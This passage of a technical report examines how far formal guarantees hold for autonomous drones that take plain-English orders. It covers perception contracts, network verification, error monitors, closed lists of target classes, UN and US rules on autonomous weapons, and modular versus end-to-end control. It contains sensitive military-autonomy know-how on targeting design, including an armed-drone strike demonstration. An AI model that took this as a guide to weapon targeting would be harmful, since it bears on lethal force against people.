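The same idea can correct errors during a drive. The software works out which true distances could have produced a reading and acts on the most dangerous one. Miao and colleagues tried this on 45 simulated driving scenarios in which errors by the original networks had led to safety violations. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them and increased driving time by an average of 2.8 percent. Miao and colleagues suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the true situation was outside the calculated range.

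Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a similar method to land a real quadcopter safely when the version without it failed. Contracts can also reveal unsafe conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studied an aircraft landing and a drone flying through gates, found that a low sun could make vision-based control unsafe.

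Contracts suit distances and positions better than the predicate "truck". A contract for "truck" would have to list conditions under which the detector always detects a truck, such as daylight, an unobstructed view and a minimum size in the image, so it would give no guarantee about a truck half hidden by a tree.

Even a computer-checked proof can rest on an untested contract. For a simulated drone flight, *ScenicProver* (2025) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove properties of the controllers and of a filter that smooths readings, but it assumes the accuracy of the position sensors, as a manufacturer might specify it. One sensor estimates position by tracking features on the ground, and its errors grow when strong wind tilts the drone. The proof covers only flights within the sensors' rated conditions.

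### Proving facts about the network itself

Software can prove some properties of a neural network directly. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Those networks take five numbers about the aircraft as input, so engineers can state what should happen for whole ranges of speeds and angles. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network.

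For images, the usual property to prove is that small changes to a particular picture won't change the network's answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on an older version of YOLO, with a main part that is a much smaller network than the original. Its images measure 52 by 52 pixels, whereas Taylor and colleagues ran their detector at 1,280 pixels. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object after any permitted change to the picture. Other tests in the competition use networks with up to 138 million parameters, so size alone doesn't rule out verification. However, a proof about one picture gives no guarantee about a picture of another truck.

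Even small camera movements make it difficult to prove that a network's answer will stay the same. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, examined a network that reports whether a runway is visible. They could prove that its answer would stay the same for 16 percent of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1 percent when it rotated by up to 1 degree. A gust can easily tilt a drone by more than 1 degree. The network had no special training to resist such changes, so one with that training might do better.

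In a separate test on traffic signs, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to a metre, the researchers could not certify a single image. Many attempts ran out of time, so the result doesn't mean the network would misread every sign.

### Monitoring the detector

Another network can watch the detector for signs of unfamiliar input or likely errors. *TRIM* (2026) uses statistics from inside a 3D object detector, collected over several frames. A monitor of this kind must choose between missing errors and raising too many alarms:

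| Share of detector errors caught | Share of error-free cases also flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At 99 percent, every version flagged more than 90 percent of error-free cases. Using eight frames instead of one helped only a little, cutting false alarms from 83 to 77 percent in one version that caught 95 percent of errors. A drone couldn't abandon its search at every alarm, but it could mark the ground below for a second look. That would be slower and still wouldn't catch errors the monitor missed.

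### When the predicate is a whole task

*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) presents HERACLEs, a robot planner in which the learned part is inside the formula itself. Each predicate is a task in plain English, such as "deliver a bottle of water to the kitchen table", and is true once the robot has completed that task. Temporal logic only connects the tasks, for example by requiring the robot to deliver a drink or an apple before it delivers a pen.

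A conventional planner selects the next task. A language model then chooses the robot's actions one at a time from a fixed list of 17, and conformal prediction determines which choices are plausible. If more than one choice is plausible, the software looks for another task that would advance the mission. If it finds none, it asks the user.

The system met its targets in simulation. With a target of 90 percent, it succeeded in 93.3 percent of missions with Llama 2 and 91 percent with Llama 3, both now old models. Dividing the mission into tasks greatly improved planning. Without help from the user, HERACLEs planned 93 percent of the hardest missions correctly with GPT-3.5, compared with 14 percent for a planner that gave the same model the whole mission in English.

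The researchers then tested how much work one predicate can hold. The mission was to deliver four objects in any order, and the target was 90 percent:

| How the formula divides the deliveries | Rate of requests for help |
|---|---|
| Four predicates, one delivery each | 10% |
| Three predicates, one covering two deliveries | 35% |
| Two predicates, one covering three deliveries | 50% |
| One predicate for all four | 85% |

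All four formulas describe the same mission, but the shorter the formula, the less of the mission conventional software controls and the more the language model controls. At the extreme, the commander's entire order could become `F order_completed`. This translation is correct, and a plan could provably satisfy it, but the proof would contain no information about the hospital zone.

The language model in HERACLEs chooses the actions, so HERACLEs is not a translator-only design. Its guarantee assumes that the robot performs every action without error, that users answer correctly, and that the robot already knows the location and label of every object. The commander's drone doesn't know where the trucks are. HERACLEs also uses co-safe LTL, which can't express G ¬hospital.

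### A test for any claimed guarantee

A reader can test a claimed guarantee by asking what computes each term in the formula. Some predicates come from position, time and maps, and others from learned perception. The commander's order contains both:

| Predicate | What computes it | What a proof about it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| hospital | Position and a map | Whether the position is accurate and the map is current |
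| home, within 20 minutes | Position and a clock | Whether the position and clock are accurate |
| searched | Position, height and camera angle | Whether the detector would have recognised a truck there |
| truck | A trained detector | Whether an object is a truck, and how many trucks the detector missed |
| photo | A signal from the camera | Whether the picture shows a truck |

Suppose a supplier claims to have verified that its drone stays out of the hospital zone and photographs every truck. A proof with a stated limit on position error can support the first claim, but the second also needs a measured miss rate for the detector. The supplier should report the weather, light, height and types of truck in the test alongside that rate, because a rate measured on clear days may not hold at night.

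The same predicate can belong to either group, depending on the vehicle. If jamming blocks satellite positioning and a neural network estimates the drone's position from camera images, "hospital" also depends on learned perception, even though the formula and the proof are unchanged.

End-to-end control, in which a single network maps camera images to steering commands, has the same perception problem. The network must still distinguish trucks from buses, which is harder in fog and darkness. However, it may have no "truck" output whose errors engineers can count or whose threshold they can adjust for night flights. Testers can still park trucks at known places and count the photographs. If a photograph is missing, they may not be able to tell whether the network failed to recognise the truck or recognised it and flew on. In a system with a "truck" predicate, a log of that predicate would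 show which had happened.

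## Does the design keep the set of target classes fixed?

A translator-only design can keep the list of class names fixed, but it has less control over which objects those names refer to. That also depends on how an order combines the names with other terms, how the translator interprets unfamiliar words, where and when the vehicle operates, and which detector it carries.

### The case for a closed list

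With a closed class list, a specification can name only the classes on a finite list, such as truck, car and boat. With an open class list, it can contain any description that somebody can put into words. The argument for closing the list has four steps:

1. Every class in a valid specification comes from the list.
2. Ordinary software rejects any specification that breaks this rule before the planner receives it.
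3. No order and no translation error can therefore make the vehicle look for a class that is not on the list.
4. Because the list is finite, engineers can test the detector on every class before anyone uses the vehicle.

The third step holds for every possible sentence, including those written to trick the language model, no matter how inaccurate the model is. Comparing a word with a list takes a few lines of code, which engineers can check completely.

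The protection holds only if the class field is an enumerated type, which accepts no values outside a fixed list, and the vehicle's own software enforces that restriction. The translator also needs a way to reject words that don't match the list, such as a "none of these" entry, so that it does not translate "ambulance" as "truck".

Somebody also has to control changes to the list of target classes. The list is not fixed if an operator can add a class from a menu during a mission, or if the language model can write to the file that holds it. An organisation could require two people to approve each change, and prevent the vehicle from starting unless the list has both their digital signatures.

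### How 12 classes become 78,732 descriptions

A commander may want "moving trucks without trailers" rather than just "trucks". Suppose the specification language has 12 classes and eight yes-or-no attributes, such as moving, covered or towing a trailer. An order can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. The table shows the number of possible descriptions. Its last column applies if testers want 95 percent confidence that the detector fails on fewer than 1 percent of images, which takes 299 correct results in a row.

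| What an order may combine | Calculation | Descriptions | Test images, at 299 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class alone | 12 | 12 | 3,588 |
| A class and up to one attribute | 12 × (1 + 8 × 2) | 204 | 60,996 |
| A class and up to two attributes | 12 × (1 + 8 × 2 + 28 × 4) | 1,548 | 462,852 |
| A class and any attributes | 12 × 3⁸ | 78,732 | 23,540,868 |

Testers could reuse images to reduce the number they need. A picture of one truck fits 2⁸ = 256 descriptions, because a description can either state the true value of each attribute or omit it. But testers would still need pictures of 12 × 2⁸ = 3,072 kinds of object, some of which would be rare.

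Testing each of the eight attributes separately would take only 96 tests for 12 classes, but this is enough only if the attributes don't affect one another. A detector might recognise trailers and covered loads well but miss trailers behind covered trucks. Errors also accumulate. If they are independent, software that reads each attribute correctly 95 percent of the time will read all eight correctly only 66 percent of the time.

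Combining terms can also bring back a class that was deliberately omitted. Suppose the list omits "ambulance", but one attribute is "has a red cross", which engineers added so that orders could exclude medical vehicles. An order that *requires* the attribute, for trucks with a red cross, uses only approved terms but picks out many ambulances. The schema could allow orders to exclude this attribute but never require it, which would leave 12 × 2 × 3⁷ = 52,488 descriptions. That rule fails if an order can put "not" in front of the whole description.

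Temporal logic makes it harder to keep the set of target classes fixed because its formulas can join descriptions with "or". With 3,072 kinds of object, formulas could pick out any of 2³⁰⁷² sets of kinds. They can also refer to the past, so "a truck that has been inside the hospital zone" can be a target class even though no list contains it.

The organisation should therefore approve a list of whole descriptions, not just class names. Thirty approved descriptions would be practical to test, but the commander would lose some of the flexibility that makes natural language attractive.

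### Words that are not on the list

People will use words that the list doesn't contain, and the translator has to decide which listed class, if any, each word means. A closed list does not constrain this decision, because every possible answer is valid. If the translator writes "truck", the effect depends on what the commander said:

| Word in the order | Relation to "truck" | Effect of writing "truck" |
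|---|---|---|
| "lorry" | Same meaning | None |
| "fire engine" | Narrower | The vehicle looks for trucks of every kind |
| "vehicle" | Broader | The vehicle ignores cars |
| "convoy" | A group that may include trucks | A single parked truck counts |

The second row is the most serious problem for a claim that the target classes are fixed, because the vehicle ends up looking for many objects the commander never mentioned. Existing translators make loose matches. For example, ConformalNL2LTL merges "car" and "vehicle", which would be a mistake if the list also included trucks.

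A synonym table can replace the language model for matching nouns to target classes. People write down which words count as "truck", and ordinary software looks up each noun. With 20 synonyms for each of 12 classes, the table has 240 entries, few enough for a person to review. The software rejects any other word or prompts the user to clarify it. This causes more interruptions, especially for units with their own slang.

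A lookup table cannot resolve words whose meaning depends on context. "Look for tanks near the refinery" could refer to armoured vehicles or to storage tanks. If both are on the list, the software should ask which one the commander meant. If only armoured vehicles are on the list, the lookup table will select them without flagging the ambiguity. The operator's display should therefore show the commander's word next to the class that replaced it, preferably with a picture of a typical example.

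### Fields that reopen the list

One text field can undo a closed list. A tool call might contain these two parameters:

```
"target":       {"type": "string", "enum": ["truck", "car", "boat"]}
"description":  {"type": "string"}
```

The first field accepts three values. The second field accepts any text, including "ambulance". This does no harm if the software only shows the text to the operator. Some detectors, however, search for whatever matches a written description. If the software passes the text to such a detector, the set of target classes is no longer fixed, even though a check of the first field will always succeed. A field for an example picture, with the instruction to find more objects like it, has the same effect.

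Engineers can still limit a detector of this kind to a closed list of classes. They can store one tested description for each class and have ordinary software send that description to the detector, so that no words from the order reach it.

Detections from other vehicles can also introduce targets outside the list. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis of the latest text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, describes networks of sensors and weapons in which the part that first identifies a candidate target and the part that confirms it may change with circumstances. A drone with three classes could receive a report of a "truck" from another drone whose detector has 50 classes and classifies different objects as trucks. The list is closed only if every source of detections uses the same classes with the same meanings.

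### What a class picks out in a given place

The term "target profile" helps separate a class name from the objects it covers. *Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, defines it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The paper contrasts this with the intended target set, the things the designers or users want to hit. A typical anti-personnel mine is meant for people, but its profile covers anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, because fewer things are that heavy.

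For the commander's drone, which only takes photographs, the equivalent of a target profile is whatever makes the detector report a truck. The match between that profile and the commander's intention depends on what is in Area B at the time. Suppose the commander is interested in military trucks and the detector never makes a mistake:

| Situation in Area B | Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Share of detections that the commander wants |
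|---|---|---|---|
| Road closed to civilians | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Market day | 20 | 180 | 10% |

The order, the list and the detector are the same in both rows. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who wants to attack armoured vehicles needs to know that civilian vehicles also fit the profile before using the weapon where both are present.

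Time matters for the same reason. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland argued in the UN debate on 31 August 2026 that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it ranges. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before a strike. The bus is no longer a lawful target, even though its class has not changed.

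A closed list also needs carefully chosen contents. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are less likely than a bus or a truck to have become civilian by the time of a strike. The ICRC also proposes banning autonomous weapons whose target profiles represent people. A closed list could support such a ban by leaving out "person", but somebody would also have to check the list for other classes that include people, such as "motorcycle with rider".

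Place and time limits can change what a class means in practice as much as a change to the list of classes would. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, lists target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements together as things to restrict, so that the people responsible can anticipate a weapon's effects. The group replaced the draft with a final report in September 2026. For a translator-only design, a test of the "truck" class in one region is weak evidence of how it will perform in another with different traffic, and a language model that can widen the search area can change what the vehicle finds without changing the class.

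### Updates

A software update can add a class to the list, and a reviewer who compares the old and new lists will see it. Other changes are harder to see because they leave the list the same but alter what the system counts as a member of a class. If engineers retrain the detector, "truck" may start to include large vans. If they lower the confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, the detector will accept more doubtful shapes as trucks. A new version of the language model may map "pickup" to "truck" where the old one chose "car".

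Overall accuracy can also conceal differences between two versions of a detector. If each version correctly classifies 95 percent of images as showing a truck or not, the two can still disagree on up to 10 percent, because they may make their mistakes on different images. Testers therefore need to run both versions on the same images and look at the cases where the answers changed, rather than compare only the two scores.

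An organisation that promises fixed target classes should therefore approve the list, synonym table, translator, detector and thresholds as one numbered release. Changing any of them would create a new release and require new tests. The GGE on LAWS draft similarly calls for a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. It also provides that states should ensure a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, including by learning during operation, without human intervention. Article 36 goes further and proposes banning systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force.

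### Older weapons and end-to-end networks

Closed lists are much older than language models. Article 36 describes weapons that compare sensor readings with a profile stored in advance: the weight of a vehicle for a landmine, the sound of a ship for some torpedoes, or a radar signature for some systems that shoot down missiles. A library of such signatures loaded before a mission is a closed class list, and operators cannot add to it afterwards by giving a spoken order.

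A fixed target class makes a system more predictable, but only a well-chosen class and a suitable location make it discriminating. A landmine's target profile cannot change and anyone can understand it, yet the mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child who weighs more than 10 kilograms.

An end-to-end network also acts under certain conditions, but these are spread across its weights rather than listed as classes. If the weights never change after training, the network is fixed in the sense that it responds the same way to the same input, but it still has no list of classes that could make it reject an unfamiliar noun.

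Developers could replace the free-text input with a menu of 12 classes, so that orders could name only those classes. This would give an end-to-end system part of the benefit, but engineers would still have no separate "truck" output to test or log.

| | Library loaded before the mission | Translator-only design with a closed list | End-to-end control with free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects the class for a mission | The people who load the library | The order, as the translator interprets it | The network, from the wording of the order |
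| Where a reviewer can find the class | In the library | In the specification and the approved list | Nowhere as a separate item |
| How a new class can enter | A new library | A change to the list or detector, or an open text field | A new phrase, or retraining |

The translator-only design keeps most of the older arrangement but adds a risk that the library did not have. A language model now chooses the class based on the person's order, and it can choose the wrong entry.

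### Is a class a target that somebody has chosen?

If the same kind of specification directed a weapon, the rules that apply could depend on whether the commander chose a class or particular objects. A commander who says "trucks in Area B" has chosen a class and a place but no particular truck, and may not know whether any trucks are there.

The current debate in the United States centers on a similar phrase in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories depend mainly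 on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A closed list of target classes would not by itself make a weapon semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what the operator selected. The definition does not settle whether "trucks in Area B" is specific enough.

The directive's wording may be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and questioned whether the definitions were precise enough for different kinds of target groups.

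The UN group has dealt with the question more directly. Its report of 4 September 2026 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. During the talks, participants argued about a sentence that refers to a "specific group of targets" and was meant to exclude some systems. According to the UN transcript, Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" because the other wording could let a system pick individual targets from a broad category.

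The Chair kept the original phrase but recorded how the group understood it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session on 4 September, the phrase refers to a grouping that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. Specifying a category or class does not exclude a system from the characterisation if the system determines the objects within it. On that reading, a weapon sent to find "trucks" would still count as autonomous if it chose the trucks itself, even if "trucks" were the only entry in its class list and the list could never change.

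A specification language can refer to a class of targets or to individual objects that a person has already marked, such as truck_1 and truck_2. Accepting only marked objects would be a much tighter restriction than a closed class list. It would also rule out orders to act on objects that nobody has found yet, and the software would still have to recognise truck_1 when the truck came back into view.

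The characterisation is not yet part of a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the states in the UN process agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status unsettled.

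## Can the modular design compete with end-to-end control?

A translator-only design is modular, with separate programs that perceive, plan and steer. Engineers have to define its predicates, skills and target classes before anyone gives an order, and developers of end-to-end systems argue that this makes a vehicle slow and rigid. In published tests, a modular system did better on multi-step robot tasks, while learned controllers flew much faster among obstacles. Engineers can combine these strengths by having a learned controller carry out one step of a mission that a specification defines.

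### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text as input and outputs actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes three parts. A vision encoder turns camera images into numbers that represent their features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into control signals. This process then repeats with new images.

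One example is π0.5-DROID, a robot-arm controller that *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares with its own system. The controller runs at 15 steps a second. It takes two camera images, the arm's position and an instruction, and produces a batch of 15 commands, each with a speed for every joint and a signal to open or close the gripper. Its training included 350 hours of demonstrations.

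A drone with such a model would not need a predicate for "truck" or a search pattern from a planner. If smoke covered half of Area B, the model might steer around it even if no engineer had thought of smoke, as long as its training had covered similar scenes.

*Evolve Vision-Language-Action Model into an Agent with On-the-fly Tool-use* (2026) argues that hand-built functions oversimplify the link between language and action, and fail when a task needs dexterity. *PILOT* (2026) argues that modular software for drone flight needs expert design and accumulates errors and delays from one stage to the next. Developers also expect a vision-language-action model to transfer what it learns between tasks and robots.

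### Scout AI's Fury

The best-known military example is Fury, from the American start-up Scout AI. New Atlas presents the case for Fury, which is that most autonomous systems follow pre-scripted plans, in effect elaborate flowcharts, and Fury would replace these with a family of VLAs. OODA Loop's company profile, *Scout AI*, adds that Fury is meant to work without satellite positioning or communications.

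Public accounts of Fury describe two different designs. When Scout AI announced $15 million in funding in April 2025, Defense One (2025) described a model that issues real-time motor commands to vehicles, which would be end-to-end control. In February 2026 the company showed the "Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", which turns a commander's objective into coordinated actions by several vehicles (Scout AI, 2026). According to TechEBlog's *Scout AI Fury Agentic Battlefield*, the orchestrator breaks the goal into steps, assigns them to the machines, watches their video and adjusts the plan. At that level Fury is a language model that plans, but it is unclear from these accounts whether a VLA also steered each vehicle.

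In Scout AI's demonstration video, a ground vehicle and two armed drones found and destroyed a truck after one order in plain English. The company says the demonstration used real hardware with no scripted or manual control. The video shows one success and gives no count of failures, so a system that succeeds one time in 20 could have produced it.

### Tests on the same robot tasks

Shen and colleagues' modular system, TiPToP, is closer to a controlled comparison. A vision-language model looks at the scene once and writes a goal such as On(crackers, tray). A conventional planner then finds a sequence of actions and a collision-free path, and the arm follows it without looking again. TiPToP and π0.5-DROID received the same instructions and starting positions in 28 scenes:

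| Type of task | TiPToP (modular) | π0.5-DROID (end-to-end) |
|---|---|---|
| One simple move | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Irrelevant objects nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instructions that need interpretation | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All tasks | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

TiPToP's designers ran eight of the scenes, where TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and the VLA in 9. A team at the University of Pennsylvania, whose members are co-authors, ran 15 others on its own robot, where TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 trials and the VLA in 27. The VLA did better than TiPToP when an object slipped, because it could detect the slip and try again.

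Shen and colleagues attribute TiPToP's advantage to its explicit goals, which specify the relevant objects, and to a planner that works out which obstacles to move first. ConformalNL2LTL's translator had no such advantage over a direct language-model planner, but that test scored plans, not physical movements.

The result depends on which VLA TiPToP is compared with. In a simulated household benchmark with nine tasks and 1,000 attempts per task, TiPToP succeeded in 46.1 percent of attempts and π0.5-DROID in 13.6 percent. Another VLA reached 41.3 percent. Models trained on data from the benchmark's simulators scored highest on eight of the nine tasks. An armed force could collect comparable data on its own bases, but seldom on ground that an enemy holds.

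### Fast flight among trees

Learned control has a much clearer advantage in fast flight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, tested five drone controllers in simulated forests of four densities, with 25 flights at each density and target speed. The table adds up the four densities, so each figure is out of 100 flights, and covers four of the controllers:

| Controller | What the neural network does | 3 m/s | 6 m/s | 9 m/s | 12 m/s |
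|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO-Planner | Nothing: conventional software maps and plans | 97 | 72 | 30 | 16 |
| Agile | Imitates an expert's trajectories | 39 | 34 | 31 | 19 |
| Newton | Sets the acceleration, which a conventional controller carries out | 100 | 100 | 93 | 89 |
| Li and colleagues' policy | Sets thrust and rotation directly | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 |

EGO-Planner has to update its map, compute a path and follow it, so at high speed the path is out of date before the drone has flown it. The delay hardly matters at 3 metres a second. Agile's scores show that replacing the planner with a network isn't enough by itself.

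Small differences in the scores mean little, because Li and colleagues developed the winning policy and each rival flew in its own simulator, with images from a shared one. Newton's scores are the most relevant to a modular design. Newton gets most of the benefit of learning while a conventional controller still holds the drone steady, so engineers could swap in a learned component for this one job.

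None of these controllers can take an order, and the networks that can are much less reliable in flight. In *Fly as Instructed* (2026), the best learned policy listed reached its goal in 54.5 percent of about 520 runs, and did so without a collision in 40.3 percent. Drone versions of two vision-language-action models, Pi0 and OpenVLA, reached the goal without a collision in 22.6 and 17.5 percent of runs. The best policy also never ended a mission correctly by itself, so its developers added a separate module to track how much of the instruction it had completed.

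Real flights and longer instructions are harder still. The best model in *AirNav* (2026) completed 53 of 200 real-world tasks. In *IndoorUAV* (2025), a version of Pi0 completed 27 percent of short indoor tasks. It completed about 3 percent of long tasks in familiar buildings, or 7 percent when another component first divided the instruction into parts. These tests measure progress in learned flight, but they don't compare it with a conventional planner given the same orders.

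### Two precedents

In April 2025 an autonomous drone called MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first such win in an international competition. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), who built the drone, report in *MonoRace* that it reached 100 kilometres an hour. Its best time in the knockout was 16.59 seconds, more than two seconds faster than any recorded human time.

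MonoRace is a modular system with a learned controller. One network finds the gates in camera images. Conventional software, which also has a map of the gates, combines these detections with a model of the drone to estimate the drone's position. A second network turns the estimate into motor commands. Bahnam and colleagues report that end-to-end vision policies had not yet matched the best modular racers.

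The race is also easy to specify: fly through 11 gates in order, twice, as fast as possible. MonoRace finished only third when four autonomous drones raced together, because it had no way to avoid the others. In January 2026 a human champion, Minchan Kim, beat a different team's drone in a best-of-nine final. They had four wins each when the drone clipped a gate and, according to DroneDJ (2026), failed to recover.

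Self-driving cars have been used far more but give less direct evidence. Waymo's robotaxis rely on detailed maps and software that explicitly represents roads and other road users, while Tesla's driving software relies mainly on a network that turns camera images into driving decisions. Both designs work on public roads, but crash records can't isolate the effect of the design because the companies also differ in sensors, maps and human supervision. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a Tesla, reportedly in its self-driving mode, killed a pedestrian on a Californian motorway, but one crash isn't enough to estimate a crash rate.

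The US Army is starting with routes that are easy to define. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a trial of vehicles from five commercial entrants, with up to $30 million in prizes. Human drivers first map approved roads on the base, and the self-driving systems then use those maps.

### Speed, computing and jamming

"End-to-end" does not always mean fast. The table shows how far a drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel during one decision by each component:

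| Component | Time per decision | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| MonoRace's control network | 2 milliseconds | 2 cm |
| LPA, a learned flight policy | 12 milliseconds | 12 cm |
| EGO-Planner | 25 milliseconds | 25 cm |
| A vision-language model with 11 billion parameters | 5.6 seconds | 56 m |

The second and third figures come from *FlightBench* (2024), which timed planners on computers suited to a drone. Its learned methods were generally quicker, though Agile took slightly longer than EGO-Planner, and they crashed more in sharp turns. MonoRace's control network has three layers of 64 neurons and runs on the flight controller. A model that understands free text needs far more computing power. A translator-only design runs such a model once per order, while a VLA runs one throughout the mission. In *SkipVLA* (2026), replacing some of the model's steps with classical planning cut energy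 use on a robot arm's onboard computer by 29 percent for one VLA and 52 percent for another.

If all the software is on board, a translator-only vehicle can finish its mission under jamming, and a VLA can continue with its last instruction. When something unexpected happens, the translator-only vehicle's conventional executive follows a prewritten branch or, if none applies, a fallback such as flying home. The VLA may improvise a better response, but no operator can see or stop it while the link is jammed.

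### New situations, new skills and testing

A conventional system can fail completely when its predicates stop working. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that navigated by square barcodes, with at least five trials per setting. Conventional software completed every mission when the codes were intact and none when half were damaged. With advice from the 11-billion-parameter model in the table above, it completed every mission when the codes were intact and 78.6 percent when half were damaged.

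The drone slowed down while the model processed the picture. If the drone passed the turning in the meantime, it flew back to where it had taken the picture. The model had to answer in a fixed format, and the software discarded any other answer. However, using a poor model was worse than using none. With a much smaller model, the drone completed no missions, even when the codes were intact.

The effort needed to add a new skill depends on whether engineers can describe it. In under a day, Shen and colleagues taught TiPToP to wipe a whiteboard by adding two predicates, one planner action and one controller. For each task in the *SkipVLA* tests, developers fine-tuned the VLAs on 50 demonstrations by a human operator. For folding cloth or handling cables, demonstrations probably take less work than writing rules, because few people could write those rules down.

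Separate modules make a system easier to test. In another 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced all 55 of TiPToP's failures to a component: 31 to the grip, 13 to errors in reconstructing an object's shape, six to the vision-language model and five to the planner. Engineers can improve the gripping software and keep their earlier evidence about the planner, though they still have to retest the whole system. By contrast, retraining a single end-to-end network can change any of its behaviour.

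Simulation cannot fully replace flight tests in either design. MonoRace's simulated lap times closely matched its real ones, but its simulations predicted crash rates less accurately because they did not reproduce vision errors. Its most reliable network succeeded in 88.4 percent of 43 real flights. Certifying authorities would want a much lower failure rate for a drone near a hospital, with either design.

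### Which missions suit which design

Two questions separate the missions: whether people can write down what counts as success, and whether conventional software can achieve it.

| Mission | Can people specify success? | Can conventional software carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol, survey or transit above obstacles | Yes | Yes |
| Fast flight through a wood | Yes: reach the far side without a collision | Only at low speed |
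| Crossing rubble with a ground vehicle | Partly: "passable" is hard to define | Sometimes |
| Close manoeuvring around a moving vehicle | Partly: a safe distance is easy, a good position is not | Sometimes |

The commander's search belongs in the first row if the drone stays above the trees. An end-to-end controller adds little because the route is simple and the drone has time to replan. If the trucks are under a forest canopy, the order is just as easy to specify, but the drone needs a different flying skill.

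### Learned skills under a specification

One hybrid keeps the specification and conventional planner, and uses a learned controller for individual steps. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach because VLAs can perform short skills but are unreliable in long procedures. Its task graphs record which steps are complete and which may come next. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLA an explicit list of steps and a pointer to the current one, which raised success on a real robot from 40 to 60 percent. A neural network produces the list, so the improvement is evidence that explicit steps help, but not that formal proof does.

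Much of the benefit comes from repeating failed steps. If each skill works 95 percent of the time and attempts are independent, a sequence of ten succeeds about 60 percent of the time. If software can detect a failed step and repeat it once, the sequence succeeds about 97.5 percent of the time.

A proof about such a mission assumes that each skill does what its specification says. Suppose the planner calls fly_through_wood, which should end inside Area B. The proof that the drone searches Area B before it returns holds only if the skill does end there. The proof doesn't cover the path through the wood, so the hospital ban needs a separate monitor. Engineers also have to measure how long the skill takes, or they can't prove the 20-minute return. If the skill works 93 percent of the time and the mission uses it three times, the chance that all three uses succeed is about 80 percent, even though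 the plan is provably correct.

### An end-to-end controller inside a boundary

The other hybrid lets a network fly the mission while conventional software checks or changes its commands, as in runtime assurance. *ImagineUAV* (2026) passes a learned drone policy's route through a conventional planner that accounts for obstacles and the drone's physical limits. In real flights, the drone succeeded 13 times out of 20 with the planner and nine times out of 20 without it. In simulation, the planner raised the success rate only from 68.7 to 70.9 percent.

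The planner sometimes kept the drone safe by departing from the instruction, usually when the learned route passed through an obstacle outside the camera's view.

A safety layer also doesn't remove every failure. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 90 and 80 percent for a real drone flying at 7 metres a second through the study's two most cluttered courses. In simulations with many moving obstacles, which the training had not included, the drone succeeded in 64 of 100 trials.

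The hybrids preserve different parts of the commander's order:

| Part of the order | Specification above learned skills | End-to-end controller inside a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Search Area B, then return | Proved, if each skill does what its description promises | Tests only |
| Stay out of the hospital zone | Needs a monitor during learned skills | A monitor can enforce it |
| Be back within 20 minutes | Needs measured time limits for each skill | A monitor can force an early return |
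| Look only for approved classes | Holds if the skill receives a class from the list and no free text | Holds only if a menu replaces free text |
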